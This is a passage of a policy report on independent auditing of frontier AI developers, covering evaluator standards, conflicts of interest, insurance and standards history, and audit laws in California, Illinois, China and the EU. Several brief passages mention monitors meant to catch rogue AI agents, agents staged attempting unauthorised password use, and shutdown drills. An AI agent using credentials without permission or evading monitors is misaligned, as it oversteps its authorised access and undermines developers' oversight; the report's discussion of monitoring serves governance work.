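| Sensitive information | The assessor may withhold hazardous details and protected intellectual property |

SecureBio, which co-developed the standard, has published how it applies each heading. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters and states publicly when its access was too limited to judge a risk. Developers see its reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio removes something, it tells readers whether the removal materially affects its conclusions.

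SecureBio also has its own rules that go beyond AEF-1. It keeps some tasks private and compares a model's results on those with its results on the rest, to detect whether tasks have leaked into training data. It also reports only summary scores, so that a developer cannot work on the individual tasks its model failed. A later version of AEF-1 could adopt both rules.

AEF-1 is weakest on conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that its checklist covers evaluation staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, but omits people who have just left the company or are about to join it. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic during METR's autumn assessment of the company, and METR could still correctly answer "no". METR disclosed this in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source,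 so it went further than the checklist required. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. A similar question would be easy to add and would close most of this gap.

AEF-1 also does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an assessor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but the investment alone would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. The public announcements do not suggest that Anthropic controls Goodfire. A standard still needs a rule for such cases, because a developer could gain from a harsh assessment of its rival.

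Even a perfect version of AEF-1 would not give an assessor access to a company. Adan and colleagues note that it presupposes an assessor with enough access to work under it. But it can make a refusal more visible, because an assessor that fills in the checklist has to show which conditions the developer did not meet, and readers can compare the answers with those from other assessments.

### The September letter

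On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei promised to host outside evaluators at Anthropic, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on the terms such evaluators need. It listed more than 100 signatories. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) later reported that more than 200 researchers and evaluators backed what appears to be the same letter.

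Besides the limits on ownership, other business and payment, the signatories want every frontier developer to host several assessment organisations with different expertise, and to let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. They also want assessors to be able to speak directly to the board. Developers should limit non-disclosure agreements, and should be able to request redactions only within a fixed time and for a few purposes, such as privacy and security.

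The signatories also ask for protection against retaliation. A developer should not sue an assessor over an unflattering conclusion, and the assessor should not lose funding because of one. These protections address the hold-up problem. The signatories also want assessors to have the same access as a developer's highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

The last demand may need matching protection for staff. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, employees who saw this will probably be careful about what they tell an assessor. A first standard could state which conversations with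 assessors are allowed.

The letter's signatories want conditions like these "standardized, codified, and enforced", and they point to AEF-1 as an early example. They don't ask for a limit on any danger, so their demands don't depend on knowledge that assessors lack. Even without knowing how often a monitor should catch a rogue agent, an outsider can say that the developer should not be able to delete the assessor's findings about the monitor.

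### The developers' forum and AVERI

The Frontier Model Forum, which its member companies fund and govern, convenes developers. Its August 2025 report divides third-party assessments into three kinds. In a confirmation, the assessor repeats the developer's tests, reviews their design, or checks the reasoning from the results to a conclusion. In a robustness assessment, the assessor applies its own methods or attacks the safeguards. In supplementation, outside experts help the developer do its own testing, for example by designing a biology test that its staff could not.

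These definitions are useful for a standard, partly because they show what should not count towards a certificate. For example, an expert who designed a developer's biology test would be a poor judge of its quality. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests that a targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from a danger threshold, with independent methods added as the model gets closer. That is a sensible way to save assessors' limited time, but it relies on the developer to know how close its model is.

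The report describes practices that member companies use or are considering. It does not bind them, and it acknowledges that they differ in their aims and methods. Developers may engage assessors "where appropriate" and give them only the minimum information necessary. The September letter instead starts from the access a senior employee has, with exceptions for sensitive data. A convenor would have to choose between these starting points before discussing details, because under the report's approach the assessor has to explain why it needs a disputed file, while under the letter's the developer has to explain why the file should be withheld.

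The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tries to work between the two groups. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that will run some pilot audits but does not mainly want to be an auditor. He calls AEF-1, which AVERI staff helped write, an early "bronze standard". He wants a more detailed "gold standard" that would cover, for example, when auditors should see information about training and whether they should work on the developer's laptops.

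A convenor might use BenchRisk, an AVERI tool that scores the quality of benchmarks, to compare developers without publishing their secrets. An auditor could apply it to a developer's private tests and report how reliable they are without revealing the questions. A committee setting a threshold could then use these reports to decide which developers' results deserve weight, though the reports would not show whether a model is safe.

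AVERI's donors include charities, individuals, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. No donor provides a majority of its funding. Five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have offered AVERI free use of their models. One donor, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), arranges insurance for AI agents and would benefit if more companies needed audits.

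### Standards for products built on models

AIUC publishes a standard, AIUC-1, for AI agents that businesses sell or use, such as a program that answers customers' calls. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. An accredited auditor checks the company's controls, and testers try to make the agent misbehave. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, which is unusually frequent.

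Companies including UiPath, which sells automation software, and ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, already hold AIUC-1 certificates. ElevenLabs obtained its certificate after more than 5,000 simulated attacks and used it to get insurance. The certificates show that buyers and insurers will accept a young standard if it addresses a practical concern, such as whether an agent leaks customers' data. They cover the agent and the company's controls around it, but not how a frontier developer trained the underlying model or what the developer's unreleased models do internally. Most of the deadlock is over these last two issues.

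Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot began without a standard. In early 2025 the government-founded AI Verify Foundation paired 17 organisations that used AI, including a hospital and a bank, with 16 specialist testing firms. Each pair worked out what could go wrong with one product and how to test for it. They often had to create test data because no suitable data existed. Many testers had to examine the steps inside an application because its final answer did not show where an error began. Testers also found that an AI system could grade another system's answers only if people checked the grader carefully.

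Pairing works well because the user knows what harm a bad answer would do and the tester knows how to provoke one. Pairing would be harder at the frontier, where there are far fewer developers than testers and each developer has more to keep confidential. But the pilot's first result would apply there too. A convenor could pair assessors with developers, give every pair the same safety claim to test, and publish what they had to invent to test it.

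| Body | Who pays | Who decides | Covers frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum | Many of its members rely on charitable donors | Assessors and research organisations | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member developers | Member developers | Yes |
| AVERI | Donors, including an insurance company and staff of developers | Its own board | Yes |
| AIUC | Investors and customers | The company, with outside advisers | Only through the products that use them |
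| Singapore's pilot | Government support, with participants contributing staff | Each pair chose its tests; nobody voted on a standard | Only through the products that use them |

The bodies are less separate than they appear in the table. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, sits on METR's board and was once its chief operating officer. Dattani also signed the September letter. Such overlaps are natural in a small field and make it easy to bring people together, but they also make agreement between several of these bodies weaker evidence than it looks.

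No body in the table gives developers, assessors, insurers and customers each a formal vote on requirements for frontier developers. The closest procedure is that of NIST, the US government's standards agency, which writes a complete first draft of a standard, called a "zero draft", and hands it to an established standards body. It then expects to have no more influence than an ordinary contributor. Its draft on AI testing sets out a general framework without specific methods, because these change too fast. Governments have also agreed on some guidance for assessors. In July 2026 their network of institutes completed its first document on best practice, which the UK AISI expects to make evaluations easier to compare.

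### Boiler owners and fire insurers

Insurers and owners have started inspection bodies before, usually after an accident. In January 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim. A year later about twenty local boiler owners founded a society to inspect and insure their boilers. Similar associations spread across Germany, and in the early 1870s Prussia began to exempt their members from state inspections. These associations later became the TÜV organisations, which still inspect cars and machinery.

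Boiler owners chose to have their boilers inspected and paid for the inspections, as AI developers do now. They had a stronger reason to want strict inspections than AI developers do, because an exploding boiler destroyed the owner's property and might kill the owner. Inspectors also saw hundreds of boilers and learned which faults were common, which no single owner could have done. The associations didn't agree on common rules for boiler materials until the early 1880s, about fifteen years after the first of them began inspecting.

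American fire insurers followed a similar order. In 1893, worried about the electric lighting at the Chicago World's Fair, they sent an engineer, William Merrill, to examine it. The next year Merrill used insurers' money to open a small laboratory for testing electrical materials. The laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories, published its first standard, for tin-covered fire doors, in 1903, after nine years of testing.

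In both cases people inspected first and wrote detailed standards later, which is encouraging for AI. Insurers could also charge more for a building with untested wiring, a power that a rating body lacks. An AI insurer could likewise offer better terms to a developer that gives assessors access.

An insurer cares only about losses it has to pay for. Suppose it covers a developer for up to $50 million. One fault has a 10 per cent chance of causing $5 million of damage, and another has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion. The expected damage to society is $500,000 from the first fault and $10 million from the second, which is 20 times as much. But because the insurer never pays more than $50 million, its expected cost from the second is only $50,000, a tenth of its expected cost from the first. Insurers who help to write a standard will therefore push for good rules on data leaks and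 faulty advice, and governments or assessors will have to push for rules on catastrophic risks.

Insurers also need a record of accidents to learn which precautions work. Boilers exploded and wires caught fire often enough to provide one. Nobody should wait for a similar record in AI, so most of the data would have to come from near misses, such as a monitor stopping an agent before it did harm. Developers know about these but have little reason to report them under their own names, which is another argument for pooling the reports anonymously.

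### LEED's pilot version

LEED, the American standard for green buildings, shows how to test a draft standard in use. The US Green Building Council, a nonprofit whose members include builders, architects and manufacturers, launched version 1.0 as a pilot in 1998. Project teams volunteered buildings and tried to earn points for measures such as saving energy and water. The council learned which requirements were unclear or too hard to document, and revised the system extensively. By the time it released version 2.0 in March 2000, twelve buildings had earned certificates under the pilot.

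Those early certificates rewarded volunteers for their effort, and the version number showed that the rules were provisional. The convenor of an AI standard could do the same. Three developers might each work through a draft standard with a different assessor and receive a certificate marked as a pilot, on condition that the convenor could publish what went wrong with the draft. The developers would share the burden of finding its faults, but they would also be the first to hold a certificate.

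LEED's pilot tested whether people could apply the standard more than whether it worked. A building could earn points for its design before anyone had measured its energy use. *Do LEED-certified buildings save energy? Yes, but…*, a 2009 study of 100 certified buildings by Newsham, Mancini and Birt, found that they used 18 to 39 per cent less energy per square metre on average than comparable ones. But 28 to 35 per cent of them used more than their counterparts, and higher certification levels did not reliably mean lower use. The physicist John Scofield reanalysed the data the same year, counting the energy lost in generating electricity, and disputed even the average saving.

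An AI pilot would run the same risk with requirements such as having a monitoring policy. It should therefore record from the start how often certified developers have incidents, so that someone can later check whether certification made a difference. Incidents are harder to measure than electricity use, because a developer with good monitoring will find more of them than a careless one.

### Developers at the drafting table

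Many people would object that developers who help to write a standard will write it to suit themselves. Critics quoted by CNBC compare this to asking the biggest banks to protect the public from a financial crisis. There is already some evidence that developers are steering the process. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, asked in its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose AI and recommended four of its own reports as a record of current practice.

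Current practice is whatever developers already do, so a standard based on it would certify them without requiring any change. The request could still be innocent, because the general framework NIST had in mind would include little about frontier models, and a separate appendix might well be more demanding. The association also has more experience of testing such models than almost anyone else.

The history of older standards gives more reason to worry. In 1980, a proposal to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring in America's National Electrical Code had passed the committee stage. Makers of steel pipes then recruited 230 people to join the association that published the code and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988, the Supreme Court refused to exempt this conduct from antitrust law.

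Including insurers does not necessarily prevent a standards committee from being used against a competitor. In 1971 an executive of the leading maker of a boiler safety device was vice-chairman of a committee that interpreted the American boiler code. He helped draft a question to the committee about the type of device a rival made. The chairman, who worked for a boiler insurer, wrote a reply that the company's salesmen used to suggest the rival's device was unsafe. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that the engineers' society that ran the committee was liable. Anyone convening AI developers would have to take care that a safety rule did not become a way to shut out a smaller competitor.

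Assessors can also skew a standard toward their own interests. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 is lenient about recent employment and donors' stakes in AI companies, and the forum's own members have ties of both kinds. The leniency may not be deliberate, since people tend to overlook conflicts that everybody around them shares. That is a reason to have an outsider draft the rules on conflicts of interest.

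The simplest safeguard is to let developers give evidence without letting them vote on the requirements that affect them. When American heart associations write medical guidelines, experts with relevant ties to drug companies can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendation. In AI, developers would supply data, point out requirements that could not work, and publish their objections. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), which proposes a European body to set evaluation standards, includes a version in which all members would have to be independent of industry. That may go too far for a first standard, since few people outside the companies have seen the systems.

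A common compromise in American safety standards is to limit any one interest to a third of the committee. On a committee of twelve, developers would have four votes, assessors four, and customers and insurers four between them. But if two of the assessors depended on developers for access to models, the developers could often count on six votes, enough to block a proposal. The committee should therefore classify members by whom they depend on rather than by job title. Makers of steel pipes once lost in committee but won at the general meeting, so the limit should also apply to the final vote.

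Developers can still reject a standard they dislike. When LEED gave timber companies less credit than they wanted, some of them backed Green Globes, a rival system friendlier to wood. Excluding developers from the vote makes a similar split more likely, but giving them a veto may produce a standard that requires nothing difficult. A committee cannot force developers to adopt the stricter standard, but customers can encourage them to by requiring it in contracts, and insurers can do so by pricing coverage differently under each standard.

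## The order in which laws and standards bodies introduce duties, assessors and criteria

Customers and insurers can make it expensive to refuse an assessment, but only a law can make one compulsory for every developer. Legislators have to decide which companies must be assessed, who may assess them, and what standard the assessor applies. They are rarely ready to decide all three, so they settle one and leave the rest for later. California began with the assessors, Illinois with the duty to be assessed, and the European Union, for most of its AI rules, with the standard.

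### Assessors first: California

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate an auditor as an "independent verification organization" if it shows expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing how to measure them. Designation is a form of accreditation, and auditors can work without it. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors, and from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering.

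The statute's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. For frontier developers, the most relevant state law is SB 53 of 2025, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An auditor that checked whether Anthropic had followed its framework would therefore probably have to register, while one that only measured how well a model can hack probably would not.

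SB 813 requires applicants for designation as auditors to propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and does not prescribe what they test. Once designated, each auditor reports annually to the agency and the Legislature on its standards and methods. The agency must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts to help identify standards. If ten auditors describe ten ways of testing a monitor, the agency can see what they have in common. This approach suits assessors who say that a sound standard must come from practice.

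But SB 813 doesn't guarantee designated auditors any practice. It states that no company has to hire an auditor, so access still depends on the developer's consent. Designation might make developers more willing, because the agency can withdraw it for conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or lapses in cybersecurity. A developer worried about its secrets would prefer to know about an auditor's security before any lapse, but cybersecurity isn't among the points the agency must at least consider when it designates an auditor. The agency should use its discretion to add it.

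Both laws contain rules on auditor independence. SB 813 lets an auditor accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. An early draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only bars them from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job there during the audit. During METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, a team member was discussing a job at the company. The final version would prohibit this if such an assessment counted as a covered audit, but it lets auditors accept a job as soon as the audit ends. According to a law firm's guide on Mondaq, auditors also may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12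 months.

According to the same guide, each audit report must cover its scope, results and limitations, the remedies for any faults, and whether the company followed its own internal safety standards, so AB 1405 makes checking the company's claims part of every covered audit. The auditor gives the report to the company. The public register contains information about auditors, so a customer could look up who is qualified to audit a developer without learning what the auditor found.

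### The effect of an audit in court

Under SB 813, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system. An early version would have given developers much more protection. It would have let California's attorney general designate private certifiers (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Developers would have had a strong reason to get a certificate and an equally strong reason to look for a lenient certifier.

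The final wording of the clause is much weaker. The guide on Mondaq says its exact meaning is unclear, but suggests that courts may count an audit in the developer's favour. An injured person could presumably also use an audit that found serious faults. California introduced assessors first, but the clause, which is its main legal reward, applies only to audits that follow "a standard identified under this chapter". Until the agency identifies one, the clause does not help a developer that lets auditors in early.

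The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405, a bill to create a register of AI auditors. At a hearing reported by Citizen Portal, its representative called the bill "premature" and warned that a register without clear standards would encourage poor audits and distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared registered AI auditors to the auditors of financial accounts and called the register a good first step. The Chamber is right that customers can learn little about an auditor's quality from a registration number. But this is a poor reason to delay the register, which will let people report misconduct and let the state remove auditors who break the rules. Without the register, the same audits could go ahead with less supervision.

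A more serious danger is that assessors will have too few customers. In 2020 a new accreditation body began preparing assessors to certify the cybersecurity of American defence contractors. The Defense Department then redesigned the scheme, and did not start requiring certification in contracts until November 2025. For years, firms that had trained assessors early had only a small voluntary programme to work on. AI assessors can at least work for developers that invite them, but few could afford to prepare for a legal duty that might never take effect.

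### The September order and the November report

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order to speed them up. The agency must now publish its criteria for designated auditors by 1 May 2027, eight months early, and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The ban on unregistered audits still starts in January 2029, so auditors may be able to register for about a year before they have to.

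The order also asked for advice on creating the missing duty. One option would require frontier developers to host a designated auditor on site, and another would require outside verification of the safety documents they already file. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that this verification would follow standards "deemed adequate by an independent verification organization". Auditors would then approve the criteria as well as apply them. This would be quick because the state would not have to agree on a standard first, but if developers were free to choose their auditors, they could also choose their standards.

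The resulting 85-page report came out on 18 November 2026 and went further. Four outside experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and that companies undergo independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. CalMatters reports that the state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. The state might also assign auditors to companies.

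Some of the proposals don't require agreement on how dangerous a model is allowed to be. They would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and demonstrate that they can shut a model down. An auditor can already check a report's timestamp or watch a shutdown drill. These requirements would make a reasonable baseline, and the incident reports would give a committee some of the evidence it needs to set stricter limits later.

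The report deals only with catastrophic risk, but it argues that a system of credentialed auditors will make it easier to assess models for other harms, such as discrimination. California already has an audit duty for one such harm. SB 1119, signed on 10 September, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

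None of the November proposals is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and in a survey cited by Jefferson Public Radio, about three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models. But Newsom is about to leave office. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", which does not mention auditors or baseline standards. Newsom himself vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required annual outside audits from January 2026 and, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, the ability to shut a model down completely.

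### Duty first: Illinois

Illinois has enacted the kind of audit duty that Newsom vetoed. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to commission an outside audit every year from 2028. Charnock and colleagues quote the clause, which calls for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The same section requires each developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and to check whether its safeguards work.

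An auditor can start without a technical standard by checking that the company's framework exists, that it covers every subject on the law's list, and that the company does what it describes. This is mostly a matter of checking the company's claims, as in American company audits of the 1930s.

Existing frameworks give an auditor little to test. Charnock and colleagues collected the commitments on outside evaluation from three of them. Anthropic's provides for evaluations by external parties "as appropriate", Google DeepMind's uses the same qualifier, and OpenAI's commits the company to working with third parties "when available and feasible". A developer could go a year without an outside evaluation and argue that none had been appropriate or feasible, and an auditor judging only compliance would find it hard to disagree. A rival that promised an outside evaluation before every release and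 missed one would fail the same audit, despite having had more outside evaluations.

New York City has imposed a similar duty since July 2023, with discouraging results. Employers there that use certain automated hiring tools must commission a yearly independent audit for bias and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a missing audit is a breach. Illinois will probably avoid this problem because its law covers only a few large companies, so a missing audit would be obvious. But even if every company is audited, the audits could reveal very little.

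### Duty first: China

China's rules for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion, and providers of those services must file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the public 16 days after the rules took effect. The national cybersecurity standards committee did not publish detailed requirements for the assessment until 29 February 2024, and a full national standard took effect only on 1 November 2025. The duty therefore came about six months before the committee's document and more than two years before the national standard.

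The February document gave providers numerical targets. For example, a provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of its model's answers must be acceptable. Before that, providers had only the general rules, some older rules for internet services, and whatever officials told them. They cooperated anyway because they could not launch without approval.

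This is good evidence that a regulator with the power to block a product can start before its criteria are complete. It is much weaker evidence about independent certification, because a provider may carry out the assessment itself and the rules deal mainly with forbidden content. An official can tell from one answer that it breaks the rules on political speech, but one answer is not enough to tell whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

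### Standard first: the EU's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety function in a machine. As with many EU product laws, the Act sets broad requirements, standards bodies work out the details, and a company that follows their standards is presumed to comply. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two such bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. The first high-risk duties were to start in August 2026.

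In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties, mainly because standards, guidance and many of the national enforcement authorities were late. The duties would start six months after the Commission confirmed that adequate standards or guidance existed, and no later than 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, they would start twelve months after that confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028. Lawmakers dropped the link to standards and kept the two latest dates as fixed start dates. This delays the duties by 16 months, or by a year for AI built into regulated products.

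The Commission's proposal to link the date to standards is the best evidence that missing standards were the main reason for the delay. If it had only wanted to give companies more time, it could simply have proposed a later date. But there were other reasons too, as more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025, complaining about competitiveness and complicated rules as well as missing guidance. Missing standards made the original date impractical, but the length of the delay was a political choice. The Commission had the legal power to write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies failed, and it chose to wait instead.

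The Act's rules on biometric systems, such as some kinds of facial recognition, suggest that assessment does not always have to wait for standards. A provider that fully applies a European standard may assess such a system itself. If no standard or common specification exists, the provider generally has to go to an approved outside assessor, who works directly from the Act's requirements.

### The EU's code for general-purpose models

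The same Act treats frontier models differently. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, although no European standard for them existed. The Act provided for a code of practice that developers can rely on to demonstrate compliance until a standard arrives. Independent experts drafted the code in about nine months, consulting hundreds of participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. By comparison, the standards for high-risk systems were still unfinished two and a half years after the Commission asked for them.

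Developers don't have to sign the code, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act and show by other means that it does. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Developers who sign therefore get the certainty they say they want, in exchange for commitments they might not make otherwise.

One of those commitments is that signatories with the most advanced models will "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. There are two main exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already shown to be acceptable. It also doesn't need them if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty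 when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is sensible in a field with a few dozen assessors, but it gives a developer a reason not to search hard for one. If California designates several auditors under its laws in 2027, a developer will find it harder to tell the Commission that no qualified evaluator exists.

The code's evaluators test models, which reveals more about whether a model is dangerous than an Illinois auditor's compliance check does. But developers who sign the code still define much of what counts as acceptable risk. The Commission can challenge a weak definition, so there is some outside check on the criteria before a standard exists.

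### ISO certificates and the federal approach

Certification can also begin before the rules for certifiers are published. ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It describes a management system for AI, in which a company needs policies, named people responsible for them, assessments of risk and impact, and regular reviews. Amazon's cloud business announced its certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, appeared only in July 2025.

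This carried less risk because certifiers already followed a general standard for management-system audits, and national accreditation bodies could check their work. Certifiers needed new rules mainly for AI-specific knowledge. The same approach could work for frontier assessments. A regulator might accept auditors who meet general audit rules, then add technical requirements a year or two later.

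ISO/IEC 42001 got started quickly partly because it avoids the hardest question and sets no limit on a model's capabilities. A developer could follow every required process, decide that a dangerous model is acceptable, and keep its certificate. The certificate is reasonable evidence that someone at the company is responsible for AI risk, but customers should not read it as evidence about the models.

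The American federal government has relied on voluntary steps. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release, down from 90 in a reported draft. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* notes that agencies had until August to define which systems the order covered, so the invitation came before its scope was clear. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord, which provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force and gives auditors no criteria. It has still had some effect, since OpenAI presents the four assessment agreements it announced seven weeks later partly as fulfilling the accord.

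A federal duty is not close to becoming law. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 with Democrats in control of both chambers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements For Federal Contractors Responding To Congress* (2026). Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so supporters of the proposed Frontier Act would have to reintroduce it. Trump has rejected new regulation of AI companies and could veto any that Congress passes.

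### Which order moves fastest

The table sets out when each measure introduces a duty, rules for assessors and criteria.

| Measure | Duty on companies | Rules for assessors | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules | 15 August 2023 | Provider may assess itself | Detailed requirements, 29 February 2024; national standard, 1 November 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Auditor must be an independent third party | The law's requirements, including the developer's own framework |
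| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, signed 9 September 2026 | None | Designation criteria: 1 January 2028, moved to 1 May 2027. Register: 1 January 2029, moved to 1 December 2027. Registration compulsory: 1 January 2029 | Working groups, no date |
| California report, 18 November 2026 | Proposed, no date | Licensing proposed, no date | State baseline proposed, no date |
| EU high-risk rules | 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, moved to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2025 | Standards due April 2025, missed |
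| EU rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Set by the code | Code of practice, 10 July 2025, until a standard exists |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | ISO/IEC 42006, July 2025 | December 2023 |
| Federal order on early access | Voluntary, 2 June 2026 | None | Scope due August 2026 |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, 29 September 2026 | None | None |

China got results fastest by introducing the duty first, but the start date mattered as much as the order. Illinois also introduced the duty first, but its audits will begin at about the same time as the EU's postponed high-risk rules. The EU's code was produced almost as quickly as China's rules because the duty had a fixed start date and the drafters knew developers would need something to follow by then. For frontier AI, setting a firm date seems to get criteria written sooner than asking a standards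 body to write them.

California's order looks fast, since the state will have criteria for auditors by May 2027, but whether assessments follow depends on why developers have been waiting. Accredited assessors with published methods could make a developer think it more likely that assessors will match its move. But in the game at the start of the report, a developer that gained 5 by letting assessors learn from its rivals would wait even if it were certain of a match, so accreditation alone would not change its choice.

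A legal penalty for refusing access would give the developer a reason to grant it. With a penalty of 2, the developer grants access if it puts the chance of a match above 50 per cent. With a penalty of 3, it grants access however small the chance. The calculation assumes that the law can be used to distinguish real access from a token visit, which may not be possible if the duty lacks good criteria.

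### Which order risks empty compliance

Supporters of starting with the duty argue that nothing else reliably gets assessors inside companies, and they can cite the precedent of American company audits. Opponents reply that a company under a deadline will buy the cheapest audit the law accepts, and that an industry may then grow up around cheap audits. Because the promises in current frameworks are vague, this order carries the greatest risk of empty compliance. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* reports that California's experts had a similar concern and wanted auditors to assess risks accurately, not put on "regulatory theater".

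Starting with the standard should carry the least risk of this, because companies know what they have to do and customers can compare the results. This order can work for hiring software, which outside researchers can study using ordinary employment data. It works poorly for frontier AI, because a committee without access to the companies does not learn what it needs to know. A missed deadline then becomes a reason for another delay, and companies have little reason to hurry a committee whose standard will bind them.

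Starting with assessors does the least harm if it goes wrong, because nobody has to rely on their audits. It also addresses early the risk that an unqualified auditor can pass a dangerous company, which tends to be left for later when duties or criteria come first. But by itself it may leave registered auditors with nothing to audit.

For frontier AI, the most promising sequence is to accredit some assessors, then impose a narrow duty on a fixed date, and then write the detailed standard from what the first audits find. The dates in the table happen to come close to this order. California will publish its criteria for auditors in May 2027, and Illinois will require its first audits in 2028. Developers could hire California's designated auditors for the Illinois audits. Under SB 813, the agency must accept audits done for substantially similar requirements where practicable, so one audit might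 count in both states.

Illinois could reduce the risk of empty audits with a small change to its law, requiring the auditor to publish a list of every commitment in the framework that was too vague to test. A developer that had promised outside evaluation "as appropriate" would still pass, but that promise would be on the list. The developer's customers could then ask for a clearer promise, and those drafting a standard would know which terms to define first.

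## What an early certificate can claim, when it lapses and who pays for it

Until the first Illinois audits in 2028, an American developer that wants a certificate has to invite an assessor and agree with it on what the assessor will judge. The resulting opinion is an early certificate, because no standard is settled yet and the assessor may not have full access. Customers may well read it as a general statement that the model is safe, so the assessor has to word it carefully.

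### What the assessor has to disclose

*Audit Cards* (2025) examined evaluation reports and found that most omitted important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the level and type of access they had. It proposes a standard summary of these facts. The table shows a possible summary for the earlier monitoring example, in which a developer claims that its monitor flags at least 90 per cent of its agents' attempts to use a password without permission.

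| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Version 3 of the monitor, on internal coding agents |
| Criteria | The developer's own claim of at least 90 per cent |
| Access refused | Interviews with the staff who read the alerts |
| Redactions | Two passages on how the monitor works, with no effect on the conclusion |
| Confidence | 188 of 200 staged attempts flagged; a monitor at exactly 90 per cent would do this well about 3 times in 100 |
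| Earlier assessments | One, by another assessor in June, unpublished |
| Expiry | 31 December |
| Voiding events | A new monitor, a new model behind the agents, new tools for the agents, or a serious incident |

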